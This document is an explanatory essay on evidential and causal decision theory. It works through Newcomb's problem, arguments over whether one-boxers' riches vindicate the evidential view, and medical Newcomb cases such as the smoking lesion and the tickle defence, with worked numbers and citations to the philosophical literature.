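# Problems for Evidential Decision Theory, and How Its Defenders Have Changed Their Positions

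## What does evidential decision theory say, and where does it part from causal decision theory?

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), a rational agent should choose the act she would be gladdest to learn she had chosen. According to its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act she expects to cause the best results. The two theories give the same answer in most everyday decisions, but they differ when an act is evidence of something good or bad that it does not cause. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the late 1960s, and critics of EDT draw their best-known objections from them.

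### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists break a choice into acts, states and outcomes. The acts are the agent's options. The states are ways the world might be, exactly one of which is true. An act and a state together determine an outcome, which should be described fully enough to include everything the agent cares about. Her utility function, u, assigns each outcome a number that measures how much she wants it, and her degrees of belief are the probabilities. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

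The difficulty is which probability to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. If he is going to pass, he reasons, studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail, it is wasted too, so he may as well not study. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, puts utilities on the same story:

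| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying has the higher number in both columns, which means it dominates studying. But this is a bad argument for not studying, because studying makes passing more likely, and a student who gives "pass" the same probability in both rows ignores that.

Evidential decision theory weights the value of each outcome by P(s | a), the conditional probability of a state s given an act a. This is P(s and a) divided by P(a), and it measures how confident the agent is in s on the supposition that she does a. Suppose the student is 90% confident of passing if he studies and 20% confident if he does not. The expected value of studying is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so he should study.

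EDT makes a general rule of this repair. The states can even drop out, since all that matters is how likely each outcome is given the act:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o), summed over all outcomes o.

V(a) is the act's news value, or how good it would be, in expectation, to learn that one performs a. An agent who follows EDT picks the act with the highest V. The formula contains no causal term, and the student's case doesn't require one, since studying is good news about the exam precisely because it improves the result.

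### Evidence without influence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a coin of unknown bias to show that one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. In a version with numbers, a drawer holds two bent coins that look alike, one of which lands heads nine times in ten and the other tails nine times in ten. Someone takes a coin at random and tosses it twice. Before the first toss, she should give the second toss a 50% chance of heads. If the first toss lands heads, she should become 90% confident that she holds the heads-heavy coin, and her probability for heads on the second toss should rise to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

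Both results depend on how the coin is bent, which is their common cause. The first toss did not affect the second, and its result is evidence about the second only because it is evidence about the bend.

Now suppose that before tossing the coin she had found a label correctly identifying it as the heads-heavy one. Her probability for heads on the second toss would be 90% however the first toss landed. The fact on the label screens off the first toss from the second. In general, a known fact F screens off an act from a state if, given F, the act provides no further evidence about the state, so that P(s | a and F) = P(s | F).

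Like the first toss, an act can share a cause with some state of the world, and so be evidence for that state without affecting it. EDT gives this evidence full weight, but causal decision theorists think it should have none.

### The causal formula, and the one difference

To leave such evidence out, CDT must separate what an act can affect from what it cannot. The philosopher David Lewis did this with dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. She may be unsure which K is true, but she cannot influence which is true. In the exam case, one K is that the student will pass whatever he does, another is that he will pass only if he studies, and a third is that he will fail whatever he does.

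CDT evaluates each act under each dependency hypothesis and averages the results, using the agent's present confidence in the hypotheses as weights:

U(a) = Σ P(K) · V(a and K), summed over all dependency hypotheses K.

V(a and K) is the value of doing a if K is true. Suppose the student's three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Studying leads to a pass under the first two, so U(study) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1. Not studying leads to a pass only under the first, so U(don't study) = 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. EDT gave the same values.

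The agreement is easier to understand once V has the same shape as U. The probability of an outcome given an act splits into cases, one for each dependency hypothesis:

P(o | a) = Σ P(K | a) · P(o | a and K).

Put this into the formula for V, collect the terms that belong to each K, and the result is

V(a) = Σ P(K | a) · V(a and K).

The formula for V(a) differs from the one for U(a) only in using P(K | a) instead of P(K). Under EDT, the agent weights each dependency hypothesis by how likely she would think it if she learned that she was doing a, while under CDT she weights it by how likely she thinks it now, whichever act she is evaluating. If her act is no evidence about which K is true, as with the student, the two weights are equal and so are V and U. The theories can disagree only when the act is evidence about something the agent cannot change.

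Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that V comes to the same total whatever partition one uses, whether or not its members are dependency hypotheses. A partition is any list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. U's total, however, depends on the partition. If we take "pass" and "fail" as the K's and give passing an unconditional probability of 0.6, studying scores −2.6 and not studying scores 2.2, which repeats the student's fallacy. Causal decision theorists, unlike evidential ones, therefore have to know which propositions lie outside the agent's influence before they can calculate anything.

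### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the two theories disagree comes from the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already guessed her choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it guessed that she would take only that box. She knows all this, and cares only about the money. The predictor's record differs between versions of the case. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a predictor that was right in 99% of previous cases.

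| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The columns are the two dependency hypotheses, that the box is full and that it is empty. Depending on what she does, she gets a million or a million and a thousand if it is full, and nothing or a thousand if it is empty.

Let utility be proportional to money. Given that she takes one box, the probability that it is full is 0.99, and given that she takes both it is 0.01. So

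V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Under EDT she takes one box, and by a wide margin.

For CDT, let p be her present probability that the box is full. Then

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. The value of p depends partly on what she expects to do, since the more confident she is that she will take one box, the more confident she should be that it is full. In this problem, that doesn't change the ranking, because p enters both lines in the same way.

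The conflict arises even if the predictor is much less than 99% accurate. Let q be the predictor's accuracy, assumed to be the same for people who take one box and people who take both. Taking one box then has a news value of $1,000,000q, and taking both has a news value of $1,001,000(1 − q) + $1,000q, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − $1,000,000q. Taking one box has the higher news value when q is greater than 0.5005.

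| Accuracy | V(one box) | V(both boxes) | Causal advantage of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 | $1,000 |
| 95% | $950,000 | $51,000 | $1,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 |

A predictor that is right 50% of the time is guessing, so the choice is no evidence about what is in the opaque box, and both theories favour taking both boxes. At 50.05% accuracy EDT is indifferent, and above that it favours taking only the opaque box.

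*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) states the condition more generally. Let r be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. EDT favours one box when the predictor's average reliability, as the agent estimates it, exceeds (1 + r)/2. The average is taken over the two acts, so the predictor can be very poor at predicting one of them. If it correctly predicts everyone who takes both boxes but only one in ten of those who take one, the average is 55%, and EDT still favours one box, with an expected payoff of $100,000 against $1,000. If each extra dollar matters less to an agent the more she has, r is larger and the threshold is higher. If the thousand were worth a tenth as much to her as the million, the threshold would be 55%.

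### Why the choice is evidence

The agent's choice does not influence the prediction, so the correlation between them must have another source. MacDermott and colleagues represent this source as a predisposition in the agent to take one box or two. The predictor detects the predisposition and the agent later acts on it, so the choice and the contents of the box have a common cause, like the two tosses of the bent coin.

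The difference between the theories can be shown on a causal diagram. An evidential agent conditions on her act, which means she supposes that she has done it and takes this as evidence about everything connected with it, including her own predisposition and so the prediction. A causal agent instead intervenes on her act. She cuts the arrow that leads into it from her predisposition, as though someone outside the situation had set the act, and considers only the act's effects.

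The two operations require different data. To estimate V, one can watch similar people face the boxes and record what they leave with. Nearly all those who take one box will leave with $1 million. To estimate U, one would run a randomised trial in which an experimenter assigns people to take one box or both in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. Apart from chance differences, the opaque box would then be full equally often in both groups, and the group assigned both boxes would leave with $1,000 more on average.

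Screening off can remove the disagreement. If both boxes are transparent and the agent sees that the million is there, or that it is missing, her choice gives her no further evidence about what the boxes contain. P(K | a) then equals P(K), and she takes both boxes on either theory. Knowledge of her own motives might screen off her choice in the same way, which is why so much of the later argument over EDT concerns what an agent knows about herself when she chooses.

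Reliable predictors of this kind are hard to find, but Lewis argued that the problem does not require one. It requires only that the agent can take a small sure gain and may also receive a large one, which her choice does not affect. She must receive the large gain if and only if some process that could serve as a prediction indicates that she will decline the small one. Another person facing the same choice can be that process, so the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure. Two prisoners who cannot communicate each choose whether to confess. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves eight. Confessing means a shorter sentence whatever the partner does, so a causal agent confesses. But suppose she thinks her partner is 80% likely to decide as she does, the figure used in *Evidential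 and Causal Decision Theory*. Confessing then has an expected sentence of 0.8 × 5 = 4 years, and silence one of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years, so under EDT she stays silent.

### Who introduced what

Richard Jeffrey, who later changed his mind about the theory more than once, gave EDT its classic statement in *The Logic of Decision* (1965, second edition 1983). Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophy in 1969 as a conflict between two principles that had both seemed sound: choose the dominant act, and maximise expected utility.

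According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker proposed the first causal formula in a 1972 letter to Lewis. It replaces the probability of a state given an act with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that would be so." Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in a 1976 discussion paper, *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, which was published in 1978. They distinguished the two theories, using V for an act's value as news and U for its efficacy in getting the agent what she wants.

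Their version assumes that there is always a fact about what would happen if the agent acted. Gallow shows what goes wrong without this assumption, using a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, then neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true. Both get probability zero, so the formula treats the bet as costing nothing. Lewis's 1981 formula, used above, avoids this by letting a dependency hypothesis specify the chances that each act would produce. The two causal formulas agree when the facts about what would happen are determinate and the outcomes cover everything the agent cares about.

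In *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, Lewis (1988) praised Jeffrey's theory as "simple, elegant, powerful, and conceptually economical" but rejected it, writing that it commends "an irrational policy of managing the news" in Newcomb problems. He acknowledged that many philosophers who understood the issues very well disagreed with him about which choice was rational.

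## Is taking one box a mistake, and does being richer prove otherwise?

The oldest objection to EDT is that people who follow it give up money they could have taken. By the time the agent in Newcomb's problem chooses, the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, so if she takes only that box, she gives up $1,000 for nothing. Followers of EDT, or evidentialists, usually reply that people who take only the opaque box end up with more money.

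### The dominance objection

The principle behind the objection, which Wolfgang Schwarz states in the blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, is that an agent should not choose an act if she knows of a specific alternative that would leave her better off. Someone who takes one box doesn't know how much she will get, but she knows that taking both would get her $1,000 more.

Schwarz also describes a subtler version, based on what the agent would prefer if she knew more. *Can you control the past?* illustrates it with a friend who can see into the opaque box. If the agent asks which choice will leave her richer, the friend will answer "take both", whether the box is full or empty. The agent knows this in advance, so it seems she should take both boxes even without such a friend. The essay still favours taking one box, but concedes that taking two looks more attractive if the predictor is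 a long-dead great-grandfather who was right 80% of the time.

Lewis accused EDT of "managing the news". In his view, the evidentialist wants the box to contain a million dollars but can do nothing to put it there, so she picks the act that would give her reason to believe it is there. Causalists, who follow CDT, think this wastes $1,000, because her choice gives her good news about the box without changing what is in it.

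Evidentialists can answer the dominance argument, because everyone agrees that dominance reasoning sometimes fails. For the student with an exam, not studying dominated studying and was still the wrong choice. Causalists think the reasoning fails there because studying helps him pass, and they trust dominance only when the act cannot affect the state. Evidentialists trust it only when the act is no evidence about the state, so they attribute the failure to studying being evidence that he will pass. The exam case doesn't show which restriction is right, since studying is both a cause of passing and evidence of it. In Newcomb's problem, the choice is evidence about what the opaque box contains but cannot affect it, so the dominance argument works only if the causalist's restriction is correct.

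The friend is harder to deal with. Because she would say "take both" whatever the box contains, her advice gives the agent no information about it. The agent's choice is as good evidence as it was before, so EDT still favours one box. The evidentialist therefore has to ignore advice from someone who knows more than she does and wants her to be rich. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), replies that whatever supports Schwarz's principle also supports a matching one for sequences of choices, and he describes cases in which causalists seem to violate this second principle.

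### The argument from riches

Lewis reported in 1981 that people who took one box were taunting people who took two: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, a paper that the journal *Erkenntnis* published in 2012, turned the taunt into an argument. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. In Newcomb problems, taking one box has a higher average return than taking both.
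2. Everyone can see that (1) is true.
3. So taking one box foreseeably does better than taking both.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces Newcomb's problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude from this that taking one box is rational. Causalists can accept (1) and (2), but they object to inferring that taking one box is rational from the fact that people who do so are foreseeably richer.

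Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, warns that one version of this argument is circular. If "average return" means the expected payoff conditional on the act, then "choose the act with the highest average return" is just EDT. He thinks evidentialists do better to start from the fact that people who take one box end up richer, and to argue that the best explanation is that they choose well.

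### Better choices or better opportunities?

Causalists have a different explanation. Suppose 1,000 people play, half taking one box and half taking both, and the predictor is right 99% of the time.

| Players compared | Average for one box | Average for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $990,000 (500 people) | $11,000 (500 people) |
| Those with a full box | $1,000,000 (495 people) | $1,001,000 (5 people) |
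| Those with an empty box | $0 (5 people) | $1,000 (495 people) |

Among people with a full box, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more than those who take one, and the same is true among people with an empty box. One-boxers are richer overall only because nearly all of them had a full box. A typical one-boxer chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while a typical two-boxer chose between nothing and $1,000.

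Wells describes a case in which one player is clearly richer because of his eye color, not his choices. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judges that the player has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only that box every month and nearly always makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and usually makes $1,000. Blue is richer, but he leaves $1,000 behind each month, and Green could not have done better. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan to look for a neural property that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. One-boxers are then usually richer because they have this property, just as Blue is richer because he has blue eyes.

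An evidentialist can agree with Wells about Blue and Green. Each knows the colour of his own eyes, so his choice gives him no further evidence about what the box contains, and EDT also favours taking both boxes. Green-eyed people who know they have green eyes do better, on average, if they take both. But players in Newcomb's problem don't know whether they have the neural property, and among people who don't know, those who take one box do better.

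This is close to Ahmed's own reply. According to Schwarz in *Why ain'cha rich?*, Ahmed grants that taking two boxes is better given the agent's situation, but says this "looks beside the point". He also grants that two-boxers would do better if the choice were repeated endlessly with the contents held fixed. But he thinks causalists have no reason to care about those repetitions that doesn't already assume CDT.

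Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, criticizes the appeal to opportunities more directly. In a Frankfurt case, named after Harry Frankfurt, someone acts for her own reasons, while a bystander stands ready to make her act that way if she wavers. The bystander never steps in, yet many philosophers conclude that the agent could not have done otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts that the bystander deprives the agent of opportunities in this way cannot also say that two-boxers never had the opportunity to make more than $1,000. Causalists who deny that the bystander deprives her of opportunities can ignore this argument.

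Other causalists want to keep a link between being rational and getting rich. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, rather than how much they have. This leads her to a new causal theory, but her opponent could fairly reply that creating wealth is already a causal notion.

### Arntzenius's bets

If a decision theory could be shown right by the fact that its followers foreseeably end up richer, then a case where they foreseeably end up poorer should count against it. In 2008 the philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed a case in which evidentialists seem to end up poorer. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of baseball games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game the agent must bet on one team. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or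 loses $1. Before she bets, a perfect predictor of her bets and the games tells her whether she will win.

If she hears that she will win her bet, betting on the Red Sox will bring $2 and betting on the Yankees only $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox will cost her $1 and the Yankees $2. Under EDT she bets on the Red Sox either way, and since they win only one game in ten, she averages 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1, a loss of 70 cents a game. A causalist reasons that the announcement alone is no evidence about which team will win, so she bets on the Yankees and averages 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2, a gain of 70 cents a game.

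Over 100 games the results are:

| Games compared | Always bets on the Red Sox | Always bets on the Yankees |
|---|---|---|
| All games | loses $70 | gains $70 |
| Games she hears she will win | gains $2 each (10 games) | gains $1 each (90 games) |
| Games she hears she will lose | loses $1 each (90 games) | loses $2 each (10 games) |

Ahmed and Price argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's work on when someone can coherently believe that she affects the past. They also argue that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. The table shows that which bettor does better depends on the population. The Yankees bettor does better over all games, but the Red Sox bettor does better both among the games that each hears she will win and among those that each hears she will lose. The agent has already heard which kind of game it is when she chooses.

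Causalists argued the same way about the boxes. They grouped players by what was in the box, which the players could not see, and found that taking both boxes did better in each group. The evidentialist instead groups bets by what the bettor has heard. Ahmed's principle is that "foreseeable" must mean foreseeable on the evidence the agent has when she chooses.

Ahmed needs the principle for a second case of Arntzenius's, in which both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. An agent who follows either evidential or causal decision theory takes both boxes and generally finds the million missing. Followers of functional decision theory, a rival theory proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, take one box and generally see a million in it. Ahmed replies that someone who sees no million cannot foresee getting one, whatever she does.

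Schwarz accepts that evidentialists don't foreseeably do worse in this sense of the word, but he asks why this sense should be the one that matters. Scoring choices by their expected payoff, conditional on the act and the agent's present evidence, amounts to checking whether they conform to EDT. On that reading, he says, the argument for EDT assumes EDT.

Wells finds a different fault in the bets. A causalist who knows how she reasons cannot count on her 70 cents. Suppose she hears that she will lose and expects to bet on the Yankees. She can then infer that the Red Sox will win, which makes the Red Sox the better bet. After hearing that she will lose, she will prefer to bet on the Yankees only if she is more than two-thirds confident that they will win, and so less than one-third confident that she will bet on them. She therefore cannot foresee that she will always bet on them. Both she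 and the evidentialist would pay a small fee to silence the predictor for the whole series.

Arntzenius's bets therefore don't refute any of Ahmed and Price's four premises, and don't show that self-aware causalists do better than evidentialists. But in this reply, "foreseeably" in (3) and (4) means foreseeably given the agent's own evidence, and causalists have no reason to accept this as the right test of a choice.

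### Wells's equal opportunities

Wells tried to build a case in which nobody could blame the evidentialist's losses on bad luck or a biased predictor. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent must take the box, but can choose to take it free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying leaves her $3,000 worse off whatever the box contains.

A predictor has also predicted whether the agent will pay for the box, and set a light. If the box holds the cheque and he predicted that she would take it free, the light is on. If it holds the invoice and he predicted that she would pay, the light is off. Otherwise he tossed another coin to set it. She can look at the light for free before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

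Suppose she looks, the light is on, and the predictor is perfect. If she pays for the box, he must have predicted that, and the light can then be on only if the box holds the cheque. She is therefore certain to gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, it has only a two-thirds chance of holding the cheque, and her expected gain is 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000, or about $2,667. The same reasoning with the light off gives the second row below.

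| What she knows | Pays $3,000 for the box | Takes the box free |
|---|---|---|
| The light is on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| The light is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| She has not looked | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

An evidentialist who looks at the light will pay for the box whatever it shows. She can predict this, and before looking she hopes not to pay for the box. So she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, takes the box free, and loses an average of $1,000 a round. A causalist looks, takes the box free whatever the light shows, and gains an average of $1,000 a round. Wells gets the same choices with a predictor that is 99% reliable.

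An evidentialist might say that she loses only because she cannot commit in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells replies that the causalist cannot commit in advance either, and still ends up richer.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which evidentialists do worse than causalists who have the same opportunities. He derives four problems from the example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each, though typically with better opportunities. He adds a case of his own in which causalists do worse with equal opportunities. One of his objections is that the two agents have different evidence at the first stage, when they decide about the fee, because the evidentialist expects to pay for the box if she looks and the causalist expects to take it free.

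The numbers partly support him. Two agents who expected to behave the same way after looking would make the same decision about the fee, whichever theory they followed. Whether the light is on or off, people who pay for the box average $333 more than people who take it free. The evidentialist ends up with less money only when we add up the payoffs over the whole sequence.

But this defence creates a problem for anyone who also argues for EDT on the grounds that its followers end up richer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, points out that the two agents also expect different things in Newcomb's problem, where the causalist thinks the opaque box is empty and the evidentialist thinks it is full. If such a difference makes a comparison unfair, Ahmed and Price's comparison is unfair too. Wells's case threatens their final inference, because the agents who foreseeably do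 worse in it are following EDT. It does not challenge premises (1) to (4), which are about Newcomb's problem.

### Weatherson's signalling game

Weatherson also has a case of his own, which he designed so that Ahmed could not trace the result to a difference in what the agents believe. A fair coin lands, and the agent sees it but the predictor does not. She announces "Up" or "Down". The predictor then guesses how the coin landed, using her announcement and his earlier prediction, which was almost certainly right, of what she would announce in each case. Her payoffs, in units of utility, are:

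| Coin and announcement | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

If the coin lands heads, any sensible agent announces Up. The theories can differ only about tails. If the predictor expects her to announce Up in both cases, the announcement is useless to him and he guesses at random. If he expects Down after tails, he takes Up to mean heads and Down to mean tails. Her expected payoffs after tails are therefore:

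| After tails | He predicted Up | He predicted Down |
|---|---|---|
| She announces Up | 34 | 40 |
| She announces Down | 22 | 44 |

Since the predictor is almost always right, an evidentialist compares 34 with 44 and announces Down. The predictor can then tell from her announcements how the coin landed, so she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

Causalists don't all agree about this table, because neither announcement is better under both predictions. Weatherson counts four families of causal theory, which give different answers. Some, including Arntzenius's, agree with EDT here. Gallow's theory is equivalent to choosing the row with the larger total, and since 34 + 40 is more than 22 + 44, someone who follows it announces Up. She always announces Up, so the predictor always guesses at random, and she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4, or 127.

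After tails, every agent believes that she would have announced Up after heads and that the predictor knew this, so Ahmed's complaint about Wells's case doesn't apply here. An evidentialist can still say that after tails, the only point where the theories differ, her choice brings 44 and the alternative 34. That is true, but she is then no longer comparing how much each theory's followers make, which was the original taunt.

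Weatherson doesn't claim to have refuted EDT. If the 400 in the table were any positive number below 60, the evidentialist would average more than Gallow's follower, but neither would choose differently. The prize is available only after heads, so it has no bearing on what to do after tails. Comparing average winnings therefore shows which theory would have been best to adopt before the game began, and agents who follow EDT or Gallow's theory don't choose on that basis. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) also concludes that evidentialists' riches in Newcomb problems do not vindicate their theory, because their success does not generalise.

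Premises (1) to (4) also hold in Weatherson's game. But an evidentialist, at least, cannot accept the principle that the rational strategy is the one that foreseeably makes people richer, because in this game it would count against EDT for the same reason that it counts against CDT in Newcomb's problem.

### Is there a neutral measure of performance?

Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who works on decision theory, thinks the problem is with judging decision theories by their performance at all. In *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, he argues that there is no agreed measure of how well a decision theory does, even on a single problem. He thinks choosing a measure is probably as hard as choosing a decision theory. He calls the task "decision theory-complete", adapting computer scientists' term for the hardest problems in a class.

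One way to measure success is by the average payoff among people who had the same evidence and chose the same act, which ranks acts as EDT does. Another is to compare the payoffs of different acts while holding fixed everything outside the agent's control, including the contents of the box, which ranks acts as CDT does. A third is to compare how much each policy would have paid from the beginning, before the agent learned anything, which favours taking one box even when both boxes are transparent.

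A track record doesn't avoid this problem. In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) shows, with a proof he calls trivial, that an agent who learns to repeat whatever has worked well ends up following EDT. But the agent is using the record to estimate each act's news value, so a causalist can accept the result and still deny that news value is the right thing to measure. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jesse Clifton and a co-author likewise argue that "winning" gives very little guidance about which theory to follow.

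The measures do agree about ordinary gambles. Wells's box would be an ordinary gamble without the predictor and the light, and insisting on paying $3,000 for it would then be a mistake by every measure.

If Oesterheld is right, evidentialists cannot use the fact that one-boxers end up richer as independent support for EDT. Causalists have a similar problem, because when they say that a one-boxer left $1,000 behind, they are comparing her with someone whose boxes had the same contents, and Schwarz admits that he has no non-question-begging justification for choosing that comparison. Wells can still object to EDT by its own measure, since before looking at the light, the evidentialist would rather be someone who will look and then take the box for free. But a causalist who knew, before the prediction, that she would face Newcomb's problem would also rather be someone who takes one box.

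## Does the theory tell people to avoid harmless acts that are only symptoms of harm?

People disagree about how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem, so it cannot settle on its own whether EDT gives bad advice. Critics have therefore looked for cases with a less disputed answer, and the best known are medical. In a medical Newcomb problem, a hidden condition causes both a disease and a harmless habit. Because the habit is a symptom of the condition, EDT seems to advise giving it up.

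### The smoking lesion

In a hypothetical world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion both causes cancer and makes people more likely to smoke. Susan mildly enjoys smoking, badly wants to avoid cancer, and does not know whether she has the lesion. Should she smoke? The philosopher Brian Skyrms described a version of this case in 1980, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) pairs it with Newcomb's problem near the start.

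Whether someone smokes has no effect on whether they have the lesion. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on the fourth chapter of Ahmed's book, Schwarz reports that almost everyone thinks abstaining is the wrong advice. *Egan and Agents* likewise notes that medical cases allow a more confident verdict than Newcomb's problem does.

Suppose smoking is worth 10 to Susan and cancer costs her 1,000. She thinks the lesion has a probability of 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she abstains. People with the lesion get cancer with probability 0.9, and people without it with probability 0.01. Then

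P(cancer | smoke) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.722

P(cancer | abstain) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188

V(smoke) = 10 − 0.722 × 1,000 = −712

V(abstain) = −0.188 × 1,000 = −188.

She abstains under EDT. Under CDT, she uses her present probability of having the lesion to evaluate both smoking and abstaining, so smoking's expected utility is 10 higher whatever that probability is.

EDT would still favour abstaining if the correlation were much weaker. Each percentage point added to the probability of having the lesion lowers expected utility by 8.9, so the pleasure of smoking outweighs that loss only if smoking raises the probability by less than about 1.1 points.

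In a version that Yudkowsky published in 2010, the habit is actually good for people. Chewing gum protects against fatal throat abscesses, but a gene that makes people prone to abscesses also makes them likely to chew gum. The death rates are:

| | Has the gene | Lacks the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
| Doesn't chew gum | 99% | 11% |

Chewing gum lowers the death rate both for people with the gene and for people without it. But if the probability of having the gene is 0.8 for someone who chews and 0.2 for someone who doesn't, the probability of death is 72.8% for someone who chews and 28.6% for someone who doesn't. EDT therefore seems to advise against chewing gum, even though it protects people, because those who chew are more likely to have the gene.

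### What changes when she feels the urge

These calculations leave out how the lesion makes people smoke. Most plausibly, it gives them an urge to smoke, and people can usually tell whether they have one.

Suppose researchers examine 1,600 people, half of them smokers. The lesion makes people smoke only by giving them the urge. Some people with the urge resist it, and some without it smoke anyway, perhaps to be sociable.

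| People compared | Smokers with the lesion | Abstainers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 640 of 800 (80%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Those who feel the urge | 630 of 700 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Those who don't | 10 of 100 (10%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |

The first row has the probabilities that Susan started with. In each of the other rows, smokers and abstainers have the lesion equally often, so the urge screens off smoking from the lesion. If Susan knows whether she feels the urge, she should use the row that describes her. Assuming that smoking is worth 10 to her either way, the news values become:

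| What Susan knows | V(smoke) | V(abstain) | Advantage of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her urge | −712 | −188 | −524 |
| She feels the urge | −801 | −811 | +10 |
| She doesn't feel it | −89 | −99 | +10 |

Feeling the urge to smoke is very bad news about her risk of cancer, but she has already felt it when she decides. Smoking gives her no further evidence about that risk, so EDT and CDT both favour smoking, by the same margin.

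### The tickle defence

This is the tickle defence, after the "tickle" of desire that Susan notices before she acts. Ellery Eells developed it in the early 1980s, and Ahmed adopts it in the fourth chapter of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The hidden cause influences the agent's choice only through her present beliefs and desires.
2. She knows enough about those beliefs and desires that her act gives her no further evidence about them.
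3. So her act gives her no evidence about the hidden cause, or about the harm that it brings.

Ahmed calls the first premise "mental causation" and the second "transparency". Eells's own argument, which Huttegger quotes from Eells's 1982 book in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), is about rational agents. Eells assumes that a common cause makes a rational person perform a symptomatic act by giving her beliefs and desires that favor it over the alternatives. He also assumes that she believes this, which matters because EDT uses her probabilities even if they are inaccurate.

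Introducing the defence he developed with Johannes Treutlein, Oesterheld says that something could influence a rational agent's act through her beliefs, her desires or her decision algorithm, which is the procedure that turns beliefs and desires into a choice. The defence deals with the first two. Oesterheld and Treutlein conclude that a Newcomb problem is incoherent if the common cause works only through beliefs or desires, because the problem assigns the agent probabilities she would not have if she knew her own mind.

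The figures from a medical study may not apply to Susan for a related reason. Most people in the study smoked or abstained according to whether they felt like smoking, but Susan has read the study and is deciding how to respond to it. If she abstains only because abstaining would be good news, she is unlike most of the abstainers in the study, and their low rate of lesions is little evidence about whether she has one.

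Yudkowsky argues that a gene that evolved long before the gum study is unlikely to work by making people read the study and act on it. A friend of Susan's has reason to worry if he hears that she has craved gum since childhood, but not if he hears that she started chewing it last week after reading that it prevents abscesses. EDT requires an agent to use probabilities conditional on everything she knows, including why she is inclined to act. So a population's average is the right figure only for someone who knows nothing that sets her apart from that population.

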